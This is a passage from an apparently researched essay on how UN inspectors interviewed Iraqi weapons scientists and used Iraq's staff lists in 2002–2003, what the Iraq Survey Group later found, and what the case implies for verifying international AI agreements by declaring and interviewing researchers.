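By the end of January 2003 Blix had far more names than he could use, most of them from the UN's own files. Before the inspectors left in March, UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and held 14, according to Arms Control Today. A fuller list from Iraq would probably not have led to many more interviews, because few people would talk to inspectors alone.

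### The right to private interviews

Paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA private access to anyone they wished to interview, "in the mode or location" of their choice. They could hold interviews in Iraq or abroad, help interviewees and their families to travel, and decide alone whether an Iraqi official could attend. Earlier resolutions had entitled the inspectors to talk to people, but not to exclude the minders, the Iraqi officials who sat in on interviews.

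The Council placed these duties on the Iraqi government, not on individual Iraqis. A chemist did not have to attend an interview or answer questions, and the government could still claim to be complying if the chemist refused.

Most conversations were not private, because minders were usually close by. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that there had often been as many as five minders for each inspector, until Iraq agreed in January to keep to about one. The IAEA told the Council that its inspectors had questioned a great many scientists, managers and technicians, mainly at work during unannounced inspections, and that the answers had helped it check Iraq's declarations.

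### The first interviews

On 24 December 2002 the IAEA (2002) announced that it had begun to interview Iraqi nuclear scientists, but would not say when, how many or whom. One of them, Sabah Abdel Nour, a professor in Baghdad who had worked in the old nuclear programme, told journalists that the inspectors had proposed a private meeting. He had asked for someone from the National Monitoring Directorate to join them, and the meeting had lasted more than an hour, according to Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002). PBS (2002) reported that he had decided against an interview abroad. He called the discussion friendly and said that most of the questions were about what Iraq had done since 1998.

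The second interview, on 27 December, went badly. The IAEA wanted to ask the metallurgist Kathem Mujbel about the suspect aluminium tubes. He refused to go to the Canal Hotel, the UN's headquarters in Baghdad, because he considered it "the Guantanamo camp", according to Dawn's *Scientist refuses to be quizzed by inspectors* (2002). They met at the Rashid Hotel instead.

Ueki, the inspectors' spokesman, then announced that the metallurgist had provided "technical details of a military programme" and that this programme had attracted attention as a possible prelude to a secret nuclear one, as UN News' *UN interviews another key Iraqi scientist as inspections continue* reports. The metallurgist denied this on Iraqi television. According to The Irish Times' *Arms inspectors talk to key scientist*, which calls him Dr Jamil, he said he worked only on restoring aluminium tubes. The Iraqi foreign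 ministry said the tubes were for 81-millimetre missiles with a range of 10 kilometres. The next day Ueki said, in a statement published by the IAEA, that he had not meant to suggest that Iraq had a secret nuclear programme.

Ueki's first statement was true in a narrow sense, since rockets are military. But any Iraqi scientist who followed the affair would have learned that within hours of a meeting the UN might announce what he had revealed, in words he had not chosen.

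In March the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, which supported the metallurgist's account. The agency had compared interviews with design documents, purchase records and the minutes of committees that had repeatedly changed the rockets' specifications. This is the clearest case that winter of interviews helping to settle a question, but the inspectors also needed the documents to settle it.

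### Refusals and acceptances

UNMOVIC did no better at first. By 27 January, Blix reported, it had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All said they would speak only at the National Monitoring Directorate or with an Iraqi official present. The IAEA's first three requests for private interviews also failed. For the third, a team flew by helicopter to a facility in northern Iraq with directorate officials on board. The person they had come to see declined to talk privately, so the team interviewed them with an official in the room, according to an IAEA press statement.

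People often came to their interviews but refused to accept UNMOVIC's terms. On 27 January one arrived at a Baghdad hotel with an official and insisted on having a witness. On 9 February, while Blix and ElBaradei were in the city to discuss the problem with the government, a biologist and a missile expert turned up and rejected the terms, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003). A senior biologist did the same three days later.

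At the talks of 20 January, Iraq had promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Just before the next round, on 8 February, it told UNMOVIC that three people who had refused had changed their minds. UNMOVIC interviewed all three on 6 and 7 February without minders or tape recorders, Reuters reported, citing Ueki, and Blix called the interviews informative. But the next people UNMOVIC invited insisted on taping their interviews, and nobody else accepted its terms until the end of the month. Seven people did so in the week before Blix's report of 7 March, according to CNN's *Transcript of Blix's U.N. presentation*. UNMOVIC made 16 more requests and held four more interviews before it left.

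| Date (2003) | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Accepted on its terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 | Blix |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | CNN |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Today |

For 28 January, the joint press statement that the IAEA published gives a total of 16 requests, while UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, reporting on the same statement, gives 13. The total of 13 fits Blix's 11 plus the two requests UNMOVIC had just made, and the 16 may also include the IAEA's three.

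Both groups of acceptances came just before Blix was due to meet Iraqi leaders or address the Council, and the government passed on the news of the first three. This suggests that Baghdad had a large say in who accepted. If so, interviews without a minder were less free than they looked, because the government would have sent people it trusted to say the right things. Some of those who accepted may also have wanted to talk all along and waited until it was safe. Blix told the Council in March that Iraq seemed to have encouraged people not to ask for officials or tapes, but that undue influence was hard to rule out inside the country.

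The IAEA was less strict than UNMOVIC about interview conditions. By mid-February it had held five interviews without an Iraqi official present, but had let the interviewees tape them and keep the tapes. It held its first two untaped private interviews in the ten days before 7 March. ElBaradei said the agency accepted poor terms because it could check interviewees' statements against other sources.

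That made sense for the IAEA, which was asking about recent purchases that had left contracts and samples behind. UNMOVIC mostly needed to know about events in 1991 for which Iraq said it had no papers, so it might have to rely almost entirely on a witness's word. Strict terms were more important there, but they meant that UNMOVIC did not speak privately to 40 of the 54 people it had asked for. The interviews that did take place were long enough to go into detail. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes sessions of about four hours with a senior scientist and two and a half with a missile expert.

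### Why a witness might want a minder or a tape

Blix told the Council that people who refused might want evidence that they had not said anything the authorities did not wish them to say. A scientist who met foreign inspectors alone could not prove afterwards what he had told them. If the inspectors then raided a warehouse, the security services might blame him, whether or not the tip had come from him. An official in the room or a tape of the interview could provide evidence of what he had said.

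A tape was almost as bad as a minder for the inspectors' purposes, because the government could ask to hear it later. If most interviewees came out with a recording, the security services would also wonder why one of them had not. UNMOVIC's ban on tapes gave witnesses some protection, since none of them had to explain why they had no tape. But it also left them without a recording to show what they had said if a spokesman misdescribed it, as the metallurgist believed Ueki had done.

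Interviewees also had good reason to fear honest mistakes. In its lessons from the inspections, UNMOVIC admitted that inspectors had tended to treat testimony like evidence in court, thinking they could dissect even an imprecise answer and later use it against the witness or his colleagues. It considered this hazardous because interpreters could easily get a meaning wrong. Many Iraqi scientists spoke fluent English, but UNMOVIC advised inspectors to assume that anyone had the right to use their own language, to reduce the chance of misspeaking.

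Excluding the minder did not guarantee privacy either. The inspectors periodically had their own offices swept for listening devices. In March ElBaradei said that the IAEA was looking for ways to calm fears that other Iraqis were listening to the interviews.

The inspectors could therefore learn very little from the refusals about who had something to hide. A scientist who knew of hidden weapons had good reason to insist on a witness, but so did one who knew of none and wanted to be able to prove that he had not made up a story about them. The answers people gave in front of minders were also hard to use, because someone who said that the programmes had ended would have said so whether or not it was true. An admission would have been far more valuable, but it was also what people were least likely to say with an official listening.

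### Interviews abroad

The Council's remedy for this was to allow interviews abroad, but the inspectors moved slowly. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still examining how such interviews might work, and on 7 March Blix and ElBaradei both said they would request them shortly. The UN withdrew the inspectors eleven days later.

Blix insisted that nobody should leave Iraq without consent, which limited what the power to interview scientists abroad could achieve. By agreeing to go, a scientist would have shown the government that he might have something to say that he could not say at home. The Council had mentioned family members without saying how far the family extended, and parents, brothers and cousins who stayed behind would have been exposed, as Curveball's relatives were. A scientist with no secrets would have had little to gain from the trip and much to lose, so inspectors could have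 inferred no more from a refusal to travel than from a refusal to talk without a minder.

Taking people abroad against their will would have amounted to abduction, and frightened captives make poor witnesses. It would also have confirmed what Iraq was saying about the inspectors. The government had publicly claimed that they were asking intelligence questions. Blix denied this, but said he might not defend every question an inspector had asked.

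The Council also did not say what would happen after the interview. The inspectors could arrange a flight, but they had no country in which to settle anyone. In the US Senate, Joseph Biden sponsored a bill to admit Iraqi weapons scientists and their families as permanent residents if they gave reliable information. Such an offer gives witnesses more reason to talk, but also the same reason to exaggerate that Curveball had. It would have worked best for facts that inspectors could go and check, such as the location of a building or a box of documents.

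ElBaradei also asked governments to let the IAEA interview former Iraqi scientists living in their countries, which avoided the problem of consent. There were probably many, since he told the Council that large numbers of skilled people had left Iraq in the previous decade. They could speak more freely than anyone in Baghdad, though some still had relatives there. Those who had left in the early 1990s could describe the old programmes in detail but would have known little about the years since 1998, which mattered most to the IAEA.

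### The search of a scientist's home

Inspectors could also use a name to find an address. On 16 January 2003 they searched the Baghdad homes of two neighbours, the physicist Faleh Hassan and a nuclear scientist called Jabouri. Blix later told the Council that intelligence had led UNMOVIC to the house where it found documents. Other tips that winter led to sites where inspectors found nothing banned, or only ordinary munitions.

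Dawn describes the searches from the residents' side. Jabouri said that the inspectors had looked in every corner, including the mattresses and the refrigerator, and had terrified his children. They had also asked him personal questions, such as where he had studied. The answer would help inspectors establish who had the skills for weapons work, but it would also interest a foreign recruiter. Jabouri denied working on the nuclear weapons programme. Hassan refused to hand over documents at his house, according to witnesses, and after a long discussion agreed to leave with the inspectors.

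Inspectors found a box of some 3,000 pages by Blix's count, or 2,000 by ElBaradei's. Much of it concerned the use of lasers to enrich uranium. The two isotopes of uranium absorb slightly different colours of light, so a finely tuned laser can knock electrons off the uranium-235 atoms alone. An electric field can then pull those atoms away from the rest. UN officials quoted by The Independent said that Iraq began trying this in the 1970s, failed, and had largely given it up by 1987 for more promising methods. Jahn reported for the Associated Press that Hassan confirmed his papers described the attempts, but said Iraq had declared the programme a decade earlier.

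The IAEA finished its review within a month. The box contained technical reports, personal notes, copies of publications, student theses, the minutes of a Standing Committee for Laser Applications, and administrative papers, some marked classified. The documents added a few details about laser enrichment, but they did not change the IAEA's earlier conclusions, and the agency already knew about every site and activity they mentioned.

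Blix and the Iraqi government disagreed about why the papers were in the house. Iraq said that researchers sometimes take work home. Blix thought that the case might not be isolated, and that Iraq had placed documents in private homes to make them harder to find. The contents favour Iraq's explanation, because the IAEA judged that these were Hassan's personal files, and a government hiding its secrets would have had little reason to hide student theses on a failed project. However, Hussein Kamel had told UNSCOM in 1995 that the weapons industries had ordered staff to take documents home, so Iraq's explanation could be true of some houses and Blix's of others.

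The search could not settle whether Iraq was storing papers with its scientists. The inspectors had chosen this house because of intelligence, so the result was little guide to what other homes held. To find out, they would have had to search a good number of homes, perhaps chosen at random from the lists of personnel. Dozens of families would then have had complaints like Jabouri's, and some of the people whose homes were searched would also have been on the list for interviews.

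The episode put pressure on Iraq to look for papers itself. At the talks four days later, the government promised to encourage people to give inspectors access to private sites. ElBaradei told the Council that Iraq should have produced the documents without waiting for a search. The minutes and theses in Hassan's box may also have supplied new names, such as those of 1980s students who had never been on a weapons payroll, though neither Blix nor ElBaradei mentioned this in public.

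### The witnesses to the destruction of 1991

Iraq did not name the most promising witnesses until February 2003. On 12 February the National Monitoring Directorate sent UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in the unilateral destruction of chemical weapons and materials in the summer of 1991. By the end of the month it had sent similar lists for the biological and missile fields.

At the talks of 8 and 9 February, Iraq had first proposed chemical tests of the ground where it said it had poured away anthrax and two ingredients of VX. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure the quantities so many years later, and he concluded that they still needed documents or testimony from staff who had handled the materials. He therefore welcomed the 83 names as cooperation "on substance", by which he meant help in answering the open questions rather than just access to sites.

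These names were more useful to him than most of those on the December list because each was attached to an event. An inspector who called in a chemist from Muthanna had to work out what to ask, but someone who had helped to empty a particular store in July 1991 could describe the containers, the lorries and where they went. Inspectors could also check the witnesses' accounts against each other. Coaching 83 people on unexpected details, such as who drove and what the weather was like, would have been much harder than coaching the Bismayah witnesses. The inspectors would have had to interview them separately and quickly, before they could discuss their answers.

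On 7 March Blix also said that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, "surely there must also remain records regarding the quantities" and other data. Iraq had claimed in 1997 that it had kept no such records.

Blix's inference is reasonable but not certain. If officials had found the names in duty rosters or transport orders, the same files might well have shown what the men were moving. But they could also have compiled a list of 83 names from memory, by asking a few of the officers in charge to recall their men. Witnesses are also more likely to remember who they worked with than how many litres they poured out.

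Blix had some grounds for suspicion. Iraq had often told him that no more documents existed, yet in January it handed over the document on chemical bombs that its officials had seized in 1998. It also produced a 193-page ledger of purchases by the body that had imported materials for the biological weapons programme. Iraq had therefore kept at least some papers relevant to the open questions. The simplest way to test his idea about the destruction would have been to ask the 83 whether anyone had written anything down.

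Even if everyone named had told the truth, their accounts would have settled only part of the material balance. It also needed a production figure, which a soldier who emptied drums into a pit would not have known. Blix made the same point about anthrax. Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed at Azzizziyah 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents. UNSCOM dug up 24 of them in the 1990s, and excavations in 2003 accounted for 104 more. These finds made Iraq's account of the bombs more believable, but they could not show how much agent the bombs had held.

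UNMOVIC ran out of time to interview most of the many people Iraq had named as participants in the destruction of biological and chemical weapons. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said in June that it had interviewed no more than a handful of them. It held 11 private interviews, across all subjects, in its last two and a half weeks in Iraq. At that rate, interviewing the 83 people named for chemical weapons alone would have taken more than four months, although a well-chosen sample might have been enough.

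Blix warned that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews", so more interviews might not have resolved much. But some of the people on the lists had taken part in destroying anthrax, one of the largest open questions, and the inspectors left before interviewing them. Iraq's official account of that destruction was wrong on at least one point, since Iraqi scientists admitted in 2004 that they had disposed of bulk biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared.

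## What the missing names turned out to mean

Colin Powell argued that a disarmed Iraq would willingly name its former weapons staff, which implied that the missing names were a sign of hidden weapons. After the invasion two months later, the United States could check this because it controlled the sites and could question the scientists. In May 2003 it set up the Iraq Survey Group, which also had British and Australian members. David Kay, the inspector from the car park stand-off of 1991, directed the search until December. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over in January 2004.

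### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Before the war, US agencies had listed over 500 sites that might hold weapons or be linked to them. Duelfer writes in *Finding the Truth* that the Iraq Survey Group's teams visited many of these sites and found no stockpiles, though they found some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared. Looters had reached many of the sites first. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its report, that Iraq had lost nearly all its capability to make such weapons in 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after that year.

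According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Duelfer told a US Senate committee that hidden leftovers from before 1991 were unlikely but that he could not rule them out. US forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011. All dated from the 1980s, so they showed how badly Iraq had accounted for its old weapons, not that it had made new ones.

Missiles were the exception. After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq's missile engineers drew up plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a 1,000-kilometre cruise missile. None went into production. Iraq did produce 76 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range by much less. These violations were in the field where Iraq had given the inspectors the most names, including those of 685 people on current missile projects. Some of them had probably also worked on the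 secret designs. In the chemical field, where the inspectors complained most about missing names, the group found no weapons programme under way.

The inference from missing names to hidden weapons was therefore wrong, but it may still have been reasonable at the time, depending on how likely a government without weapons was to hand in a short list. Suppose an official thought in December 2002 that Iraq was as likely to have hidden weapons as not, and that a government hiding weapons would hand in a short list 95 times out of 100. If a disarmed government would do so only 20 times out of 100, as Powell's argument implies, the short list should have raised the official's estimate of the chance that Iraq had hidden weapons from 50 to 83 per cent. If a disarmed government would do so 80 times out of 100, the estimate should have risen only to 54 per cent.

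The second assumption was closer to the truth, but few people in Washington considered it. The CIA had judged in October 1991 that Iraq broke the rules mainly to keep its options open, and much less because it feared revealing what it had done. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has worked with captured Iraqi records and officials' private papers, thinks this judgement was sensible in 1991 but that nobody seriously revisited it. As early as 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq was no longer a threat to the region and that the remaining task was accounting.

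The CIA had more direct evidence than the missing names. According to the National Security Archive, it had recruited Naji Sabri, the foreign minister who defended the list, as a source, and had secretly approached Iraqi scientists. Sabri and the scientists denied that Iraq had the weapons. They could have been lying or misinformed, but their denials were about weapons, while a missing name did not show what the person was doing.

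### What the former weapons staff did after 1991

Saddam Hussein did try to keep the weapons programmes' scientists. His secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, wrote in detention that Saddam told them in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds", while Iraq destroyed everything else. Jafar Dhia Jafar, his former science adviser, said Saddam had told the directors of state companies to stop key scientists from leaving the country. Jafar thought this was the only step Iraq took to prepare for a return to weapons work.

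Many scientists stayed in state employment. Saddam offered his senior nuclear scientists whatever they needed in 1999, and raised salaries at the atomic energy commission tenfold between 2001 and 2003. He also ordered its head to keep the nuclear scientists together, but this seems to have had limited effect, since the IAEA found in early 2003 that the old centrifuge group had largely broken up. The Military Industrial Corporation grew from 42,000 employees in 1999 to 63,000 in 2002, and lists that stopped at 1991 would have missed most of the newcomers.

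The group concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of his weapons once the UN lifted its sanctions. It described its evidence on how he preserved the means to do so as extensive but "fragmentary and circumstantial". He had no written plan, and no group of planners apart from himself. His minister of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, said that Saddam had asked in 1999 how long it would take to set up chemical weapons production. Huwaysh told him that mustard gas would take six months, and Saddam never raised the subject again. Imad al-Ani, the VX specialist whom Hussein Kamel had named in Amman, alleged that Saddam was looking for chemical weapons scientists in 2000. Others said the leadership was trying to hold its scientists back. Braut-Hegghammer found records of scientists proposing new weapons projects in the early 2000s, and of their superiors refusing because the work would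 violate UN resolutions.

If Iraq had no secret programme, its list could not have left out that programme's staff. Most of the missing people had worked in programmes that had ended, and Saddam hoped to use their skills later. That gave Iraq a motive to hide its scientists, but it did not hide the ones who mattered most to it. Saddam put the most effort into keeping the nuclear scientists, and the IAEA found that Iraq's nuclear list covered the great majority of the essential staff.

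### Contradictory orders

Iraq's weapons staff had received contradictory orders for more than a decade. In 1991 Hussein Kamel told Saddam's secretary that he would have scientists hide all evidence of the biological programme in their homes. Later, official orders forbade hiding evidence. One employee of the Military Industrial Corporation told the Iraq Survey Group that he had signed an affidavit in 1993 accepting that the penalty for breaking UN restrictions was death, and had signed two more like it by 1999. After Kamel fled in 1995, about 500 nuclear scientists and officials signed promises not to hide equipment or documents. When Huwaysh demanded the same of his staff in 1997, again on pain of death, they handed in rooms full of papers. He passed these to the National Monitoring Directorate and did not know what it did with them.

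Staff could also be punished for hiding too little. In July 1998, UN inspectors waited at the entrance to air force headquarters for over an hour before finding the document on chemical bombs there. General Amin, the directorate's head, told the Iraq Survey Group that the brigadier in charge should have used that hour to hide it. A court sent the brigadier to prison for five to ten years. Saddam then set up a committee under the directorate to purge the arms industries of records on past banned programmes. The directorate had some spare copies of declared documents destroyed and went on concealing papers that might cause trouble. Four years later it had to list the people who had worked on the banned programmes.

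The leadership changed course when the inspectors returned, and in December 2002 it told military commanders to cooperate completely. Braut-Hegghammer's lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023) describes orders to admit inspectors even without an Iraqi minder, but also never to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, and its officials feared that someone would overhear the words and treat them as evidence. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Amin did the same in early 2003, and only some of his staff complied.

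A former official of the directorate told the Iraq Survey Group that interviews had been one of the regime's main worries before the inspections. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that as late as February 2003 Huwaysh told scientists at a security meeting that the Americans and the UN inspectors wanted to use them as tools for their "hostile intentions". The intelligence service had bugged hotel rooms and listened in on inspectors in the 1990s. It avoided this in 2002 and 2003 for fear of detection, but a scientist invited to a Baghdad hotel could not have known that.

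### How far to trust the detainees

The Iraq Survey Group had much better access to witnesses than the UN inspectors had. It interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, but few could speak freely, and the senior ones were prisoners who feared trial. The group reported that many detainees avoided sensitive subjects, repeated things the interviewers already knew, or blamed people who were dead or abroad and could not contradict them. Hussein Kamel, who had run the programmes and was dead, was an obvious person to blame. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a presidential adviser, talked at length but always denied any part in the gas attacks on the Kurds, while Sabir al-Duri, a former intelligence general, described his own involvement in organising assassinations.

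Most interrogators were not weapons specialists, and many analysts left soon after they began to learn the subject. Duelfer valued the few who had been UN inspectors, including a British missile expert who could tell quickly when an engineer was lying. The group also questioned some former weapons staff without detaining them. Most were willing to help at first, but they began to avoid the group after American officials said publicly that technicians might stand trial. Many later feared that insurgents would kill them for cooperating.

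These weaknesses matter most for findings about Saddam's intentions, which are hard to establish because the evidence comes mainly from subordinates who were guessing what he wanted and from Saddam himself, who was careful about what he revealed. The finding that Iraq had no stockpiles is much firmer. After the war Iraqis had good reasons to reveal hidden weapons, since the Americans were paying for information and prisoners could hope for better treatment. People did offer tips, but these almost never led anywhere, and many were frauds aimed at a reward. The group also checked testimony against captured papers and the regime's financial records.

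### Why the list was short

Iraq had decided in 1991 to hide its past work. Hussein Kamel told Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to write only about activities that were "known already". According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on attempts to coerce Iraq, the country's leaders followed this rule through the 1990s. They admitted only what they thought other governments could prove, because they expected each new admission to bring more punishment rather than an end to sanctions.

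This policy helps explain why Iraq declared so few people in its FFCDs, but it does not explain the December list very well. Under Kamel's rule Iraq would have repeated all the names it had already given the UN, but the list left some out. The policy fits the quick supplements better, since Iraq added its 183 chemical names in March, soon after UNMOVIC set out how many of Muthanna's staff it knew about. But the threat of war was also growing, so it is hard to say whether Iraq was responding to what the inspectors knew or to the troops on its border.

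Iraq had reasons to conceal some groups of people. Its officials did not want to implicate the security services, which had been closely involved in the biological programme and had carried out much of the unilateral destruction in 1991. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials discussing what to disclose often mentioned the Nuremberg trials. They also feared that Iran would sue over chemical attacks. Saddam's son Qusay ordered officers of the Special Security Organisation, which protected the president, to hide its staff rosters when inspectors came. The people most likely to have been left off the lists on purpose had guarded or used weapons, or knew of crimes, and Iraq would have wanted to protect them whether or not any weapons were left.

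Officials who were afraid to volunteer anything could have produced a short list without being ordered to. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that could not get sanctions lifted either by denying its past or by admitting more of it, and whose subordinates often did not do what it wanted. Anyone compiling the list had to consider that a new name might prove an earlier declaration false, and that Iraq's enemies might call this a material breach. Leaving a name out was easier to defend to superiors than adding one. The same officials removed historical information from the December 2002 declaration that Iraq had given the UN years before. This is the best parallel to the missing names, because in both cases Iraq withheld things that the inspectors already had on file.

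Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the nuclear inspections, describes a similar trap in a passage quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020). If Iraq had admitted to a machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would only have asked what else it had not declared. Naming a forgotten engineer would have prompted the same question.

Iraq did lose records. Special Republican Guard soldiers had moved the weapons archive around Baghdad for years. After Kamel fled, they burned about a quarter of it in two days before someone decided to leave the rest at his farm and blame him. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them. The purge that began in 1998 destroyed more. But lost records cannot account for names that Iraq found within eight days in March 2003, or for those in its own FFCDs, which the directorate presumably still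 had. Lost records better explain the missing technicians and the staff of plants that had closed long before.

Sabri's letter about the organisational chart supports the idea that Iraq read the request narrowly. Since 1991, Iraq had answered inspectors' questions as narrowly as it could, leaving them to work out the rest. Blix's request could also be read narrowly, and an official who chose the narrowest reading could feel safe. Narrow reading and fear are therefore hard to tell apart, and together they seem the most likely explanation for most of the names missing in December.

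Iraq also had reason to worry about the safety of the people it named. Israel had begun to target Iraqi nuclear scientists for assassination in the 1970s, and the CIA's secret approaches to scientists show that foreign agencies were still interested in them. However, Iraq's list covered the nuclear scientists best, although they had faced the greatest danger. Concern for people's safety may have delayed the list or reduced the detail in it, but it did not determine who was on it.

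Many officials resented the inspections and thought they were pointless. Saddam used to tell his ministers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In February 2003 Amin told Blix and ElBaradei that war would come whatever anyone did. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former UN inspector asked them about the old material balance, because they had thought such questions were only a ruse. People who believed this had little reason to search for the names of retired technicians. But Iraq supplied most of its additional names in the last weeks before the war, when Amin was at his most pessimistic, so resentment alone cannot have kept the names back.

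Some commentators think that Saddam left doubts about his weapons to deter Iran or a revolt at home. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this idea in the Iraqi records. It would also be an odd explanation for the list, since Iraq was telling the world that it had no weapons.

### Incomplete declaration, concealment and violation

Governments that discussed the list in early 2003 often failed to distinguish three findings that need different evidence. A declaration is incomplete if someone who belongs on it is missing. Concealment means that somebody deliberately left the person out. A continuing violation means that the state still has banned weapons or is still working on them.

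| Finding | Evidence that would establish it | Iraq in 2002–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete declaration | A reliable record of a person who should be on the list and is not | Established: the list omitted people named in Iraq's own FFCDs |
| Concealment | Orders, hidden papers or testimony showing that officials withheld a name on purpose | Established for the 1990s and for security service rosters, but not for most of the names missing in December |
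| Continuing violation | Weapons, materials, purchases or current work | Established for missiles, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |

Banned weapons, concealment and incomplete lists can each occur without the others. Iraq declared the Al Samoud 2 openly, but the missile still broke the range limit. After the summer of 1991, Iraq hid records of chemical and biological weapons it no longer had. In December 2002 it left out chemists it had named years before, so the omission concealed nothing.

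Blix distinguished between these findings in his reports to the Council. Negroponte had good grounds for calling the list incomplete, but he would have needed other evidence to show that weapons existed. The inspectors could respond to an incomplete list by sending Iraq the missing names and asking about them, as UNMOVIC did with the chemical staff in March. If Iraq had refused to discuss particular people, or had claimed that they never existed, suspicion of concealment would have been much stronger. Even then, the inspectors would have had to visit workplaces and examine purchases to find out whether anyone was still making weapons.

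### Proving a negative

UNMOVIC later described Iraq as "trying to prove the negative", which it thought very difficult for any inspected country and often impossible. It dated the problem mainly from Kamel's defection in 1995, after which inspectors were more sceptical and increasingly expected Iraq to show that nothing was left. One lesson it drew was that proving the negative is "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

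In January 2003 Blix had put the burden of proof on Iraq. A state with good records can meet that burden, but Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and lied about it. UNMOVIC thought this had made it almost impossible for Iraq to convince anyone that it was holding nothing back. General al-Saadi told the Iraq Survey Group that destroying the weapons unilaterally had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait. UNMOVIC contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their programmes and invited inspectors in. Inspections there went smoothly, and the inspectors accepted the declarations.

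A staff list is hard to verify because a government that hands one over is also claiming that nobody else belongs on it. Inspectors can check each name, but they can test that claim only by looking for people who were left off. Finding one proves the list is incomplete, but if they find nobody, they may just have looked in the wrong place. Even if Iraq had named all 3,500 people in the UN files, there would still have been the question of who was missing from both the list and the files.

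UNMOVIC also judged in hindsight that the inspections had largely disarmed Iraq and had deterred it from restarting its weapons programmes, and the Iraq Survey Group's findings support that judgement. The inspectors achieved this without ever having a complete list of programme staff.

### What became of the scientists

The Americans had their own list of wanted Iraqis, called the Blacklist. They had compiled it from the same intelligence that had been wrong about the weapons, but many of the people on it proved useful witnesses. US forces held the most important prisoners at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. Al-Saadi gave himself up in April 2003 and insisted that Iraq had no banned weapons. Rihab Taha, the biological weapons scientist, remained in custody until December 2005.

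Obeidi gave American officials centrifuge drawings and parts that he had buried in his garden, and later moved to the United States. Braut-Hegghammer found that some other Iraqis had hidden valuable documents against orders, either to sell or to keep until the regime fell. In December 2003 the US State Department announced a programme to employ former weapons scientists on civilian projects, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad.

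## What the Iraqi case implies for declaring AI staff

When the US State Department offered civilian work to Iraqi weapons scientists in 2003, a similar scheme already existed for Soviet ones. Since 1994 the International Science and Technology Center had kept nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the centre as a precedent for monitoring where AI researchers work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity. It contains a draft treaty, which no government has adopted, for a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people.

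### What AI proposals say about people

The draft treaty would require states to give far more detail about computer chips than about researchers. Within 120 days, each state would hand over a register of its AI chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. The article on checking research does not require a register of people, but it lets inspectors interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and monitor their employment. Inspectors would need to know who these researchers are, so somebody would have to compile a list.

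Scher (2026) describes something closer to a declaration in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Organisations and individuals likely to do banned research would "declare themselves" to the inspectors and accept monitoring. Organisations might also submit regular statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research was under way. Scher thinks these statements would cost little but be useless against a highly competent cheat.

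Other authors concentrate on getting staff to talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They suggest that employees could privately read some of what their employer has told the inspectors and regularly meet the inspectors in person. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, had already proposed inspecting AI developers through interviews and documents. They noted that a cheat could defeat whistleblowing by keeping the organisation small.

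Some proposals hardly involve staff at all. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an inspectorate that would first look for anomalies in data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, then visit sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions that the IAEA interviews scientists, but recommends audits of data centres.

Iraq appears in this literature mostly in passing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case of a government that obstructed inspectors because it feared exposing its security apparatus. Scher does not name Iraq, but refers to the 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which the government ordered after the search for Iraqi weapons failed. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997, which the agency drew up largely because Iraq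 had hidden so much from it. These references concern secrecy and intelligence, and none deals with Iraq's lists of staff.

No international agreement in force appears to oblige states to name their AI researchers. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to report each year how many scientists, engineers and technicians work at their biodefence facilities. These reports give numbers but not names, as Iraq's did under UNSCOM's biological annex.

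### Asking for the names

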